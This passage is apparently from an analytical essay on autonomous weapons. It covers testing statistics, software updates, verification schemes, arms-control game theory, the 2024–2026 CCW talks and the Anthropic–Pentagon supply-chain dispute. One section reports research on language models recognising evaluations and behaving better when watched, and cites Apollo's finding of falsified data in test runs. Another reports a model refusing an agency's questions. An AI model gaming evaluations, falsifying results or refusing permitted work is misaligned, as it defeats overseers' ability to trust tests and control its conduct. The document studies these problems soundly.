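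These numbers are too optimistic if the trials resemble each other. Engineers who drive the same ten lorries past the weapon 300 times each have 3,000 results but know about only ten lorries. They can also miss a weakness that appears in rare conditions. If 30 of the 3,000 trials are in snow, and the weapon passes them all, the engineers can only rule out a failure rate in snow above about 1 in 10.

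Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials, since a computer might run 300,000 of them overnight. Stop Killer Robots warned the expert group that realistic simulations can indicate the behavior of only simpler, deterministic weapons. That seems slightly too strong, because a simulation can also reveal a serious fault in a complex system, which engineers can then confirm on a test range. But the campaign is right that a simulation without failures doesn't show how a complex weapon will behave. The weapon may have a fault that depends on something the programmers left out of the simulation, such as the patches of ground that Shaya's network had learned to use in place of the vehicles.

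### When the result lapses

A month of successful trials is evidence about only one version of the software. If the manufacturer sends out an update every two weeks in response to changes in the enemy's jamming, the army will replace each version before engineers can finish 3,000 trials of it.

The December 2025 draft called for a new legal review only when a modification has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Engineers can often trace what a change to ordinary code affects, but with a neural network they may have to repeat the tests to find out whether the impact was significant. For example, retraining a single layer of van Woerden and colleagues' network changed its results far more in clear weather than in snow.

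Engineers can rerun the old trials on each update, which will catch many things that the update has broken. Passing those trials is weaker evidence that the weapon has improved, especially if the engineers used failures in them to write the update, because the update may fix those cases without making the weapon better in others.

A weapon that keeps learning in the field creates the same problem without an update. If 20 drones each learn from different missions, the army soon has 20 versions and has tested none of them. The army could switch off learning during missions, collect the data, and release the improvements as a tested update, but its drones would then adapt more slowly to new camouflage. Even if the software stays the same, the test result may no longer hold when the army moves the weapon to a battlefield unlike the test range.

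Designers can avoid much of this repetition by keeping some limits in separate hardware. A timer, an attack counter or a circuit that disarms the drone west of the river doesn't need new trials whenever the recognition software changes, as long as an update can't alter it. Limits by type of target do need new trials, because the recognition software itself applies them.

### Models that recognise a test

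General-purpose models have to be tested in many more situations. A recognition network responds to a picture, but a model that plans strikes also responds to orders, maps, messages and what happened an hour ago. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation, such as whether the link works or whether the order mentions a deadline, allow more than a million combinations. Running 3,000 trials of each would take over three billion trials. Engineers therefore have to assume that the model behaves similarly in similar situations, which is risky given how much the wording of the scope changed GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulation.

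The models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported that the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests. The share in which it recognised the test could be higher, because a model may do so without writing it down.

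These are older models, but Apollo Research and AISI had the same concern about their tests of GPT-6 Astra.

The effect on the rule for trials can be severe. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it always keeps to its limits in those. Only the other n(1 − a) trials reveal anything about its behaviour in real use, so a clean result rules out only failure rates above:

3 / [n(1 − a)]

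If the model recognises 90% of its tests, 3,000 clean trials count as only 300, and the engineers can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. On the same assumption, the 17 cases of falsified data that Apollo found in 10,000 runs would mean a rate of 1.7% in real use. Nobody knows what share of its tests a given model recognises, and if that share is close to 100%, further trials of the same kind provide almost no further evidence.

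A model that recognises a test may behave better, but it may also attack more freely if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. In that case, the test overstates the danger. It would be worse if a model mistook a real war for another exercise, which might happen if it had been trained in simulated wars.

Armies could make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real orders, map formats and message traffic. They could also replay recorded missions, much as OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks. But a replay is realistic only while the model makes the same choices as the original crew. If the model sends the drone somewhere else, someone has to invent what the drone's camera would have seen.

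### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to work out what it is computing, so that engineers don't have to rely on its behaviour alone. For a recognition network, this could reveal that a high score for "tank" comes from the soil around the vehicle. For a general-purpose model, it might reveal that the model has recognised a test. When Anthropic researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that the model's good results had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

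Methods that search a network's internal activity work best when researchers know what they are looking for. They can't yet show that the network contains no other harmful rule. Suppose a model has learned to stay east of a river only while there are radars on the east bank. Engineers who search its internal activity and find no sign of this rule may have looked for the wrong pattern.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases. For weapons, they mainly help engineers combine evidence about separate protections. For example, a strike west of the river might occur only if the planning software sent the drone across and the separate disarming circuit also failed. If trials show that each failure happens less than once in 1,000 missions, and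 the two are independent, a wrongful strike happens less than once in a million missions. Testing the whole system to show this would take three million trials, while testing the two parts separately takes about 6,000.

This argument depends almost entirely on the planner and the circuit failing independently. Jamming could mislead both at once, and the real failure rate might then be close to 1 in 1,000. In a safety case, engineers at least have to write this assumption down, so a reviewer can challenge it. For a general-purpose model, the safety case would also have to include the claim that the model behaves in war as it did in tests, and current evidence can't support that claim to anything like one part in 1,000.

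### The terms that states deleted

According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft of the expert group's report required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. As these terms are ordinarily used, a weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it consistently does what they intended. It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what it did and why, and explainable if people can understand the reasons for its outputs. The draft also called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments".

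Before the group's March session, some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the text, Reaching Critical Will recorded. The language was back by July. On the Thursday of the final week, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that some of them did not regard these as agreed terms in the law of war or think they had a shared meaning. He tried to keep the terms by adding an explanation of what each required, but the report the group adopted contains none of these terms. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, though it doesn't attribute this cut to either.

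The remaining measures cover the weapon's life cycle. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting that they rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". He had explained on the Thursday that this wording was chosen because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. An army could perhaps meet the requirement by having a good manual, even if its commanders never read it. Testing isn't on Human Rights Watch's list of cuts, so some provision on it probably survived, and so did the legal reviews. But a duty to test doesn't set a standard for what result is good enough.

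The states that objected had a reasonable point about vagueness. The law professor Rain Liivoja, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), notes that the group had repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" and never agreed on it. The term has a basis in existing law, and engineers can assess it technically. But it is open-ended and overlaps with the other three terms, and states find it hard to set criteria in advance. Another objection is that armies want to be unpredictable to their enemies. This seems weak, because a commander can know exactly where a drone will and won't attack without telling the enemy.

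Liivoja concludes that a future instrument should spell out what predictability requires. The rule for trials suggests one way to do so. The instrument could require a state to declare, for each weapon, the highest failure rate it accepts, the conditions in which it tested that rate, and the changes that would require a new test. After the November conference, the ICRC again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, Anews reported.

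### What a rival can see

Another government can't see a limit that consists of software, even if the limit has been perfectly tested. In 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. According to Lawfare, Turkey's president of defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Looking at the aircraft wouldn't settle the dispute, because the same drone could attack with or without a pilot's command.

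*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) concluded that outsiders have virtually no way to verify that a weapon's software lacks an autonomous option. Armies would consider an inspection of their code far too intrusive. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that an army that allowed an inspection could upload a different version after the inspectors left.

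Inspectors can check some physical limits. They can see whether a surveillance drone has a warhead or anywhere to mount one, and a drone with neither can do little harm. They can estimate a drone's range from its battery or fuel tank. If a separate circuit arms the warhead only while a radio signal arrives, they can block the signal and check whether the warhead still arms. An army could later add a warhead or a bigger battery, but it would have to modify each drone, while one software update can reach thousands. The radio test shows that the weapon needs a signal, but not whether a person or a computer is sending it.

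Altmann would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and mounting points, as they did under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. He accepts that it is too late for such a ban because about 40 countries already own armed drones. Gubrud and Altmann also expected that a serious programme would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, which would be hard to hide. That is less reassuring now that manufacturers can test in simulation and on the battlefield, and add autonomy to drones already in service.

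Existing treaties offer mixed precedents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspections under the START nuclear treaties and the chemical weapons ban, and notes that Russia stopped allowing START inspections in 2023. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some unverified bans, such as the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But armies gave up little in those cases, and they might have to give up a great deal with autonomous weapons.

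### Sealed records of each attack

Since inspectors can't establish in advance that a drone will wait for a human command, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards that it did. Their scheme is for a treaty that would ban most autonomous weapons and require a human decision for every attack by a remotely operated one. With Altmann's later additions, it works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon keeps its own record of firing.
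2. A program computes a hash of each record. This is a short code that changes if anybody alters a single bit of the record, and from which nobody can reconstruct the original.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash with the time of the command. It sends both to a second glass box on the weapon.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link. The army keeps the records themselves.
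5. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

A match proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack. The times and the exchange between the two boxes are good evidence that the station and the weapon were in contact and that the command came before the shot. The rule for trials also applies to random checks of the records. If the organisation opens 300 records chosen at random and finds a human command in all of them, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the recorded attacks lacked one.

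An attack by an unregistered drone isn't recorded, so it leaves no hash. Investigators would need other evidence, such as wreckage or a witness who noted the time, and would then ask the army for the matching record. Altmann suggests two further signs of cheating: reactions too fast for a person, and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

A hash also can't show that the record was genuine when the army made it. The army could stage the video of the operator, and software that generates realistic video makes this easier than it was in 2013. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. Even a genuine video may show somebody pressing a button every three seconds, which satisfies a rule requiring a human command but is little evidence of judgement.

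Jamming may also cut the link to a drone with target lock just before impact, so the exchange between the two boxes fails even though a pilot chose the target. For weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station beforehand, and he says the rules for such weapons need more work. He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons, which is plausible for a large aircraft but less so for a small drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once.

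The scheme exposes fewer secrets than an inspection of the software. Someone who stole the database could still learn from the times in it how many recorded attacks the army had made and when. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would find "only strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. The opened records are more sensitive, since they show how good the cameras are and how operators work. Altmann would delay their release by months, though probably not much more than a year, so the enemy could still use them in a war that lasts four years.

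### Adapting the records to targeting limits

States that allow autonomous weapons within limits, as the ICRC proposes, would have no human command to look for in each record. They could instead have the army seal the mission settings before launch, including the permitted area, duration, number of attacks and target profile. After a disputed strike, the army would unseal the settings so that investigators could compare them with the time and place of the explosion. The settings would prove which limits the commander had set, but proving that the weapon had loaded them would also require a tamper-resistant chip on board to confirm it, and the rival would have to trust the chip.

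The target profile is probably the most sensitive setting, because an enemy who learned what the weapon looks for could design better camouflage. If the army computed a separate hash for each setting, it could reveal the area and the time limit while keeping the profile secret. It would have to add a secret random number to each setting before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could discover the time limit by hashing every plausible value until one matched. But if the profile stayed secret, investigators couldn't check a limit by type of target, such as a rule against profiles that represent people.

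Armies could also deposit a hash of each software version that has passed legal review. If the enemy captured a drone intact and could read its memory, a neutral laboratory could check whether it carried an approved version. This would help with Altmann's worry about updates after an inspection by showing that the software had changed, but it would not show what either version does. Armies would also have reason to encrypt or erase a drone's memory to keep the enemy from copying the software.

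*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about AI agents in business but also covers autonomous weapons, proposes a more ambitious design. A register would link each AI system to an identified legal person. Each system would carry rules written for both lawyers and computers, and software would check each act against them as it happened. The paper suggests treating a military mission plan as one such set of rules.

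Such a register could let an army prove which officer answered for a weapon and which rules applied at the time of a strike, which would help a court or an internal investigation. It would help a foreign government much less unless that government could see it, and showing it would expose the army's AI systems, its chain of command and possibly its plans. The foreign government would also have to trust that the register was complete, even though the army that filled it in could leave out any weapon it wanted to hide.

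## Whether governments and companies keep the limits they set

A government can drop a limit that works perfectly, and in a war it may have strong reasons to. It may want the military advantage, or it may fear that its enemy is about to drop the same limit. A simple game theory model helps separate these motives.

### Two states and one limit

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have both said that their autonomous weapons will attack only armoured vehicles. Each must now decide whether to keep this limit. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, and the values for B are the same with the roles reversed.

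| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3 | 1 |
| A drops the limit | 4 | 2 |

A gains by dropping the limit whatever B does. If B keeps it, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B drops it, A gets 2 instead of 1. B reasons the same way, so both drop the limit and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state certain that its rival will keep the limit would still do better by breaking its own promise.

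Now suppose that dropping the limit alone is worth only 2.5. A should then keep the limit if it expects B to keep it, since 3 is more than 2.5, but should still drop it if it expects B to drop it. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once each side trusts the other enough. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep the limit. Keeping it is worth 3q + (1 − q) to A on average, and dropping it is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q), so keeping it is better only when q is above 2/3.

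A side gains more from dropping the limit alone when the forbidden attacks have more military value. Detection and reprisal reduce that gain. Suppose B notices with probability d that A has dropped the limit, and then drops it too, leaving each with a payoff of 2. Dropping the limit now gives A an average of 4(1 − d) + 2d, or 4 − 2d. If B would notice three times out of four, the average is 2.5, so good detection can turn a limit both sides would break into one they can keep.

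With these numbers, d has to be above 1/2 for restraint to be the better choice. If better AI made the forbidden attacks more valuable, so that a state got 6 from dropping the limit while its enemy kept it, d would have to be above 3/4. This is discouraging for limits that exist only in software, since outsiders can hardly check them. Reprisal must also come soon, because a state that expects to win the war in a week has little reason to worry about what its enemy will do in a month.

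The model leaves out that real rivals are seldom in equal positions, and that a government has to satisfy generals, allies and voters who value different things. Some limits are also worth keeping whatever the enemy does, because they protect the army that sets them. For example, a commander has reason to keep drones out of an area full of friendly troops even without a treaty.

### Submarines, lasers and landmines

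In the London protocol of 1936, the main naval powers agreed that submarines must follow the same rules as surface warships when attacking merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a safe place, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats on the open sea generally didn't count as a safe place. Germany joined the same year.

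The rule took away most of what made submarines useful. A submarine had to surface to follow it, where a merchant ship's gun could sink it, and had no room for the people it was supposed to rescue. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently because its captain mistook the liner for an armed ship. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and ram them if they could. Germany lifted its restrictions step by step and in August 1940 declared unrestricted warfare in the waters around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

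The rule failed because breaking it had too much military value, and each side's reprisals gave the other a reason to go further. Poor detection doesn't explain the failure, since sunken ships are hard to hide. Fear of reprisal did little to restrain the United States, because Japan depended far more on imports by sea and Japanese submarines concentrated on warships. The legal penalty was also small. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, citing similar British and American conduct.

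The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has held so far. It is a protocol to the CCW, so states agreed on it by consensus in the forum that now deals with autonomous weapons. They agreed on it before any army had used such lasers widely, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale and the United States had one in development. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and damage cameras. A government that dropped the ban would face public disgust and gain very little, because a soldier close enough to blind an enemy could usually shoot him instead.

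The record on landmines is more mixed. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated the 1997 treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members had agreed only to tighter restrictions the year before. More than 160 states joined the ban, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. Most of the states that joined didn't expect to be invaded and could see that old mines kept maiming civilians for decades.

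After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice of withdrawal in 2025. The Baltic states left in December of that year, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Their governments argued that the threat had grown and that they should not deny themselves a weapon that Russia used heavily in Ukraine. In the model's terms, they had been keeping the limit alone for years. This mattered little while war seemed remote, but the difference between 1 and 2 became important once they feared an invasion.

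Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the convention, so a greater threat doesn't by itself make a country leave. The five countries that left did so openly and lawfully, with six months' notice, and the weaker CCW rules on mines still apply to them. If a state is at war, its withdrawal cannot take effect until the war is over. Ukraine instead announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, a step the text doesn't provide for.

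A drone built to keep working when its communications are jammed loses its main advantage if a person must approve every strike, much as submarines lost theirs when they had to surface before attacking. But unlike a submarine's victim, the drone's target may never learn that the rule was broken, which makes it more tempting to break it secretly.

### Three years of drafting

The CCW's expert group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, according to in den Bosch's September statement to the United Nations preparatory meeting. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Delegations could therefore negotiate the wording of rules without first deciding whether they would be legally binding.

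The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after the late deletions. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed provisions over roughly the last 15 hours, in a closed session without UN cameras or civil society observers. According to the summary, each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many as others, and small delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments. The Post relied on three unnamed people, and neither government answered its questions. But Austria complained on the record a week later that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes "at last minute".

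The group removed references to the weapons' design and development, as well as the requirements of predictability and reliability. It also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to the law of war, according to a Human Rights Watch list reported in Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. The narrower scope matters mainly for police, because human rights law governs their use of force. Removing the references to development matters because a government can most easily build limits into a weapon while engineers are still designing it.

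The reported deletion of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI is harder to confirm. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports it, also citing the Washington Post. But Human Rights Watch's list of deletions, as Politis gives it, does not include it, and the summaries of the July draft mention no duty to review every target. The Post may have seen a later draft, or it may have read a looser provision on human control more strictly than the drafters did.

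### What governments say they want

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. It said that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons, that they have big advantages and could reduce the harm of war, and that discussing them in any other forum would be counterproductive. If Russia means this, the model's numbers don't describe its position, because Russia would rank both sides dropping the limit at least as high as both keeping it. Neither trust nor inspections would then give it a reason for restraint.

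The United States praised the September report, especially its definition and its paragraphs on control and human judgement. It wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed a mandate of several years, with more sessions and with subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law, as a "confidence building and transparency measure". President Trump was blunter at the UN on 22 September, where, according to RTVI, he rejected any attempt to build a global scheme for controlling AI.

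The American proposal for voluntary exchanges would help most where the payoff from dropping the limit alone is only 2.5 and distrust is the obstacle, because information about a rival's practice can raise q. It would not help where that payoff is 4.

China's brief statement supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a new mandate acceptable to everyone. That sounds closer to the position of the treaty's supporters than to Russia's, but much depends on what the rules would cover. In a 2022 working paper for the same group, China distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The features it listed for the unacceptable kind included that nobody could stop them after launch and that they could evolve beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning only that kind would require them to give up almost nothing.

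India asked states not to stigmatise emerging technologies and said that countries "inhabit different security realities". The second point is a fair objection to a model that assumes two identical states, because a country with a large army and a hostile neighbour may lose much more from a limit than a country with neither.

Supporters of a treaty argue mainly against further delay. Austria said that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches" to interpreting the law, and that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Panama doubted that it was worth keeping a group that would repeat the debates of the past ten years, and proposed cutting its meetings to five days if states chose to keep it. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and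 Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement on 12 November calling for negotiations before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice".

That last argument is stronger than it may look. States agreed to ban blinding lasers when few officers had planned operations around them. Once an army has bought thousands of autonomous drones and trained its soldiers to depend on them, keeping a limit means giving up something it already has. The Russian argument could still be right for some weapons, such as an accurate drone that replaces artillery. But that is a reason to write the limits carefully, and it doesn't show that states need none.

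In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews. The committee decides by majority, so no single country could block the resolution, but it is not binding. Support was about as wide in 2023, when 164 states voted for the committee's first resolution on the subject, although that one asked for much less. More votes from small countries would make little difference unless the main opponents changed their positions.

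### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. On the first day Russia objected to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society groups, so delegates had to continue in informal sessions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules and finishing them within a year. A clear majority backed a slower plan for a binding protocol by 2028. The United States reportedly wanted to allow five years.

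Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed how the wording changed over the last two days:

- On Thursday evening, the main parts of the text stood in square brackets, which mark wording in dispute. "Consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
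- During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about two in the morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

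Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but Yeni Şafak reported that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, also said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

Accounts differ on how far the United States shares the blame. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text and got what they wanted. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise. Both accounts may be accurate, since a government can oppose a treaty without disrupting the conference. The two governments opposed a binding mandate, as did Israel according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer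 Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

Antena 3 also lists France among the countries against a binding law, although France told the preparatory meeting in September that the new mandate could be one for negotiations. Head Topics describes France as seeking both binding and non-binding provisions, which would explain how each side could count it as an opponent. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, was among the countries that expressed support for or openness to a new protocol.

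The expert group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". She is right, but the group must again agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding instrument there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), any deal is likely to be based on the "lowest common denominator". At the start of December, this mandate was still the most recent step in the CCW.

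Løvold concludes that states serious about limits will have to pursue them elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997 and opponents of cluster munitions did in 2008. South Africa and South Korea, like Russia, warned against splitting the discussion between forums. A treaty without the main military powers would at first bind mostly countries that were unlikely to break it, but it could still somewhat influence the powers that stayed out. The United States never joined the mine ban, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The European withdrawals suggest that such a treaty is weakest when a member faces an armed neighbour that has not joined.

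National rules can change faster than treaties because no other government has to agree to the change. RTVI reports that the Pentagon is rewriting its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Trump ordered the update in June and allowed 90 days for it, but the department had not published a new version by late September.

### Anthropic's limit

Companies that supply AI to armies can also set limits, and in 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the American military to one it did not want. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into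 AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February.

Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also keeps other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

In a statement explaining his refusal, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He didn't argue that such weapons were wrong in principle, and he had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. If models became reliable enough, this reasoning would no longer support the limit, and Anthropic would need a different argument to keep it, such as the one from human dignity.

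The limit also covered fewer uses than the public dispute might suggest. According to RTVI, the Washington Post reported that the American military used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify almost a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If people formally approved those strikes, Claude was providing decision support, which the limit did not cover.

### Two courts and two laws

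Hegseth had used two separate legal powers, and the courts have so far ruled differently on them. In August a federal court in California found his action unlawful under one, which it read as requiring a bad motive by the supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one under the other, a 2018 law on supply chain security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges didn't dispute the California court's finding about Anthropic's motives. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require hostile intent, while the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that it did.

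The department's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and, in another case, Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable, noting that Anthropic itself said it builds restrictions into Claude. According to the opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the company might have "noble intentions", but the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

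Developers train limits into all of the leading models, and a model trained to refuse some requests will sometimes refuse a lawful one by mistake. If a supplier can lose its military business for building in such limits, other developers have a reason to remove them from the models they sell to armies, where the limits could matter most.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*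 (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak support for a forecast. No decision had become public by the start of December.

Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. On 11 September it was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Anthropic still sells to other parts of the government, which the ruling does not prevent. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that the company had just made its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 available to approved American public-sector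 teams through Amazon's government cloud.

### Terms that other companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days of Anthropic's refusal. In principles published on 8 July, OpenAI says its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. On its face, this limit is close to the one for which the department excluded Anthropic.

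The contract wording that OpenAI published at the time of the agreement was weaker. It allowed all lawful uses and barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The 2023 directive does not require approval of each strike, so this wording may permit much that the July principle seems to forbid. Unless the two sides have since changed the contract, the department could reasonably rely on it.

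OpenAI added two protections. The contract cites the 2023 version of the directive, and the company says that a later, looser version would not loosen the contract. This could soon matter, given the Pentagon's rewriting of the directive. OpenAI also provides its models only through the cloud, not for installation on a weapon. A drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a data centre, so this is a practical barrier as well as a promise. However, a model in the cloud could still plan strikes for many drones before they take off.

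Other companies seem to have accepted weaker terms. According to press reports, xAI agreed in February to allow "all lawful use" of its models on classified systems. Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April. The terms reportedly include a statement that the department should not use Google's models for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but they give Google no right to veto lawful operations. In 2018, after staff protests, Google had promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

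The companies' position was somewhat like that of the two states. If every leading developer had insisted on the same limit, the department would have had to accept it or do without the best models. Once one capable supplier agreed to the department's terms, a rival that refused lost the business and could no longer prevent the use it objected to. Anthropic's refusal still delayed the department, which needed months to replace Anthropic's models, and it made the question public.

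### Who should set such limits

The department argues first that elected governments and their officers, not companies, are responsible for how a country fights. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that the company behind it won't decide halfway through that the operation violates its terms. Arms manufacturers don't normally choose the targets of the missiles they sell. A company also can't see the intelligence behind an operation, so it might block a strike that would have saved lives.

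Anthropic's side answers that a manufacturer knows best what its product cannot yet do, and may refuse to sell it for uses that would be unsafe. The department could have bought from another company without labelling Anthropic a risk. The former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials support a rehearing, and the company's backers think its position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank close to Trump has urged the court to refuse the rehearing, citing the company's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

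The department is right that a private company should not have the final say over lawful military operations, but this argument is weaker as a justification for the label. Anthropic stated its limits openly and in advance, so the department could plan around them or choose another supplier. The majority worried that the company might secretly change Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. That worry is reasonable for any AI supplier, but the two sides could have addressed it more directly by specifying the model version in the contract and having the department test each update before using it.

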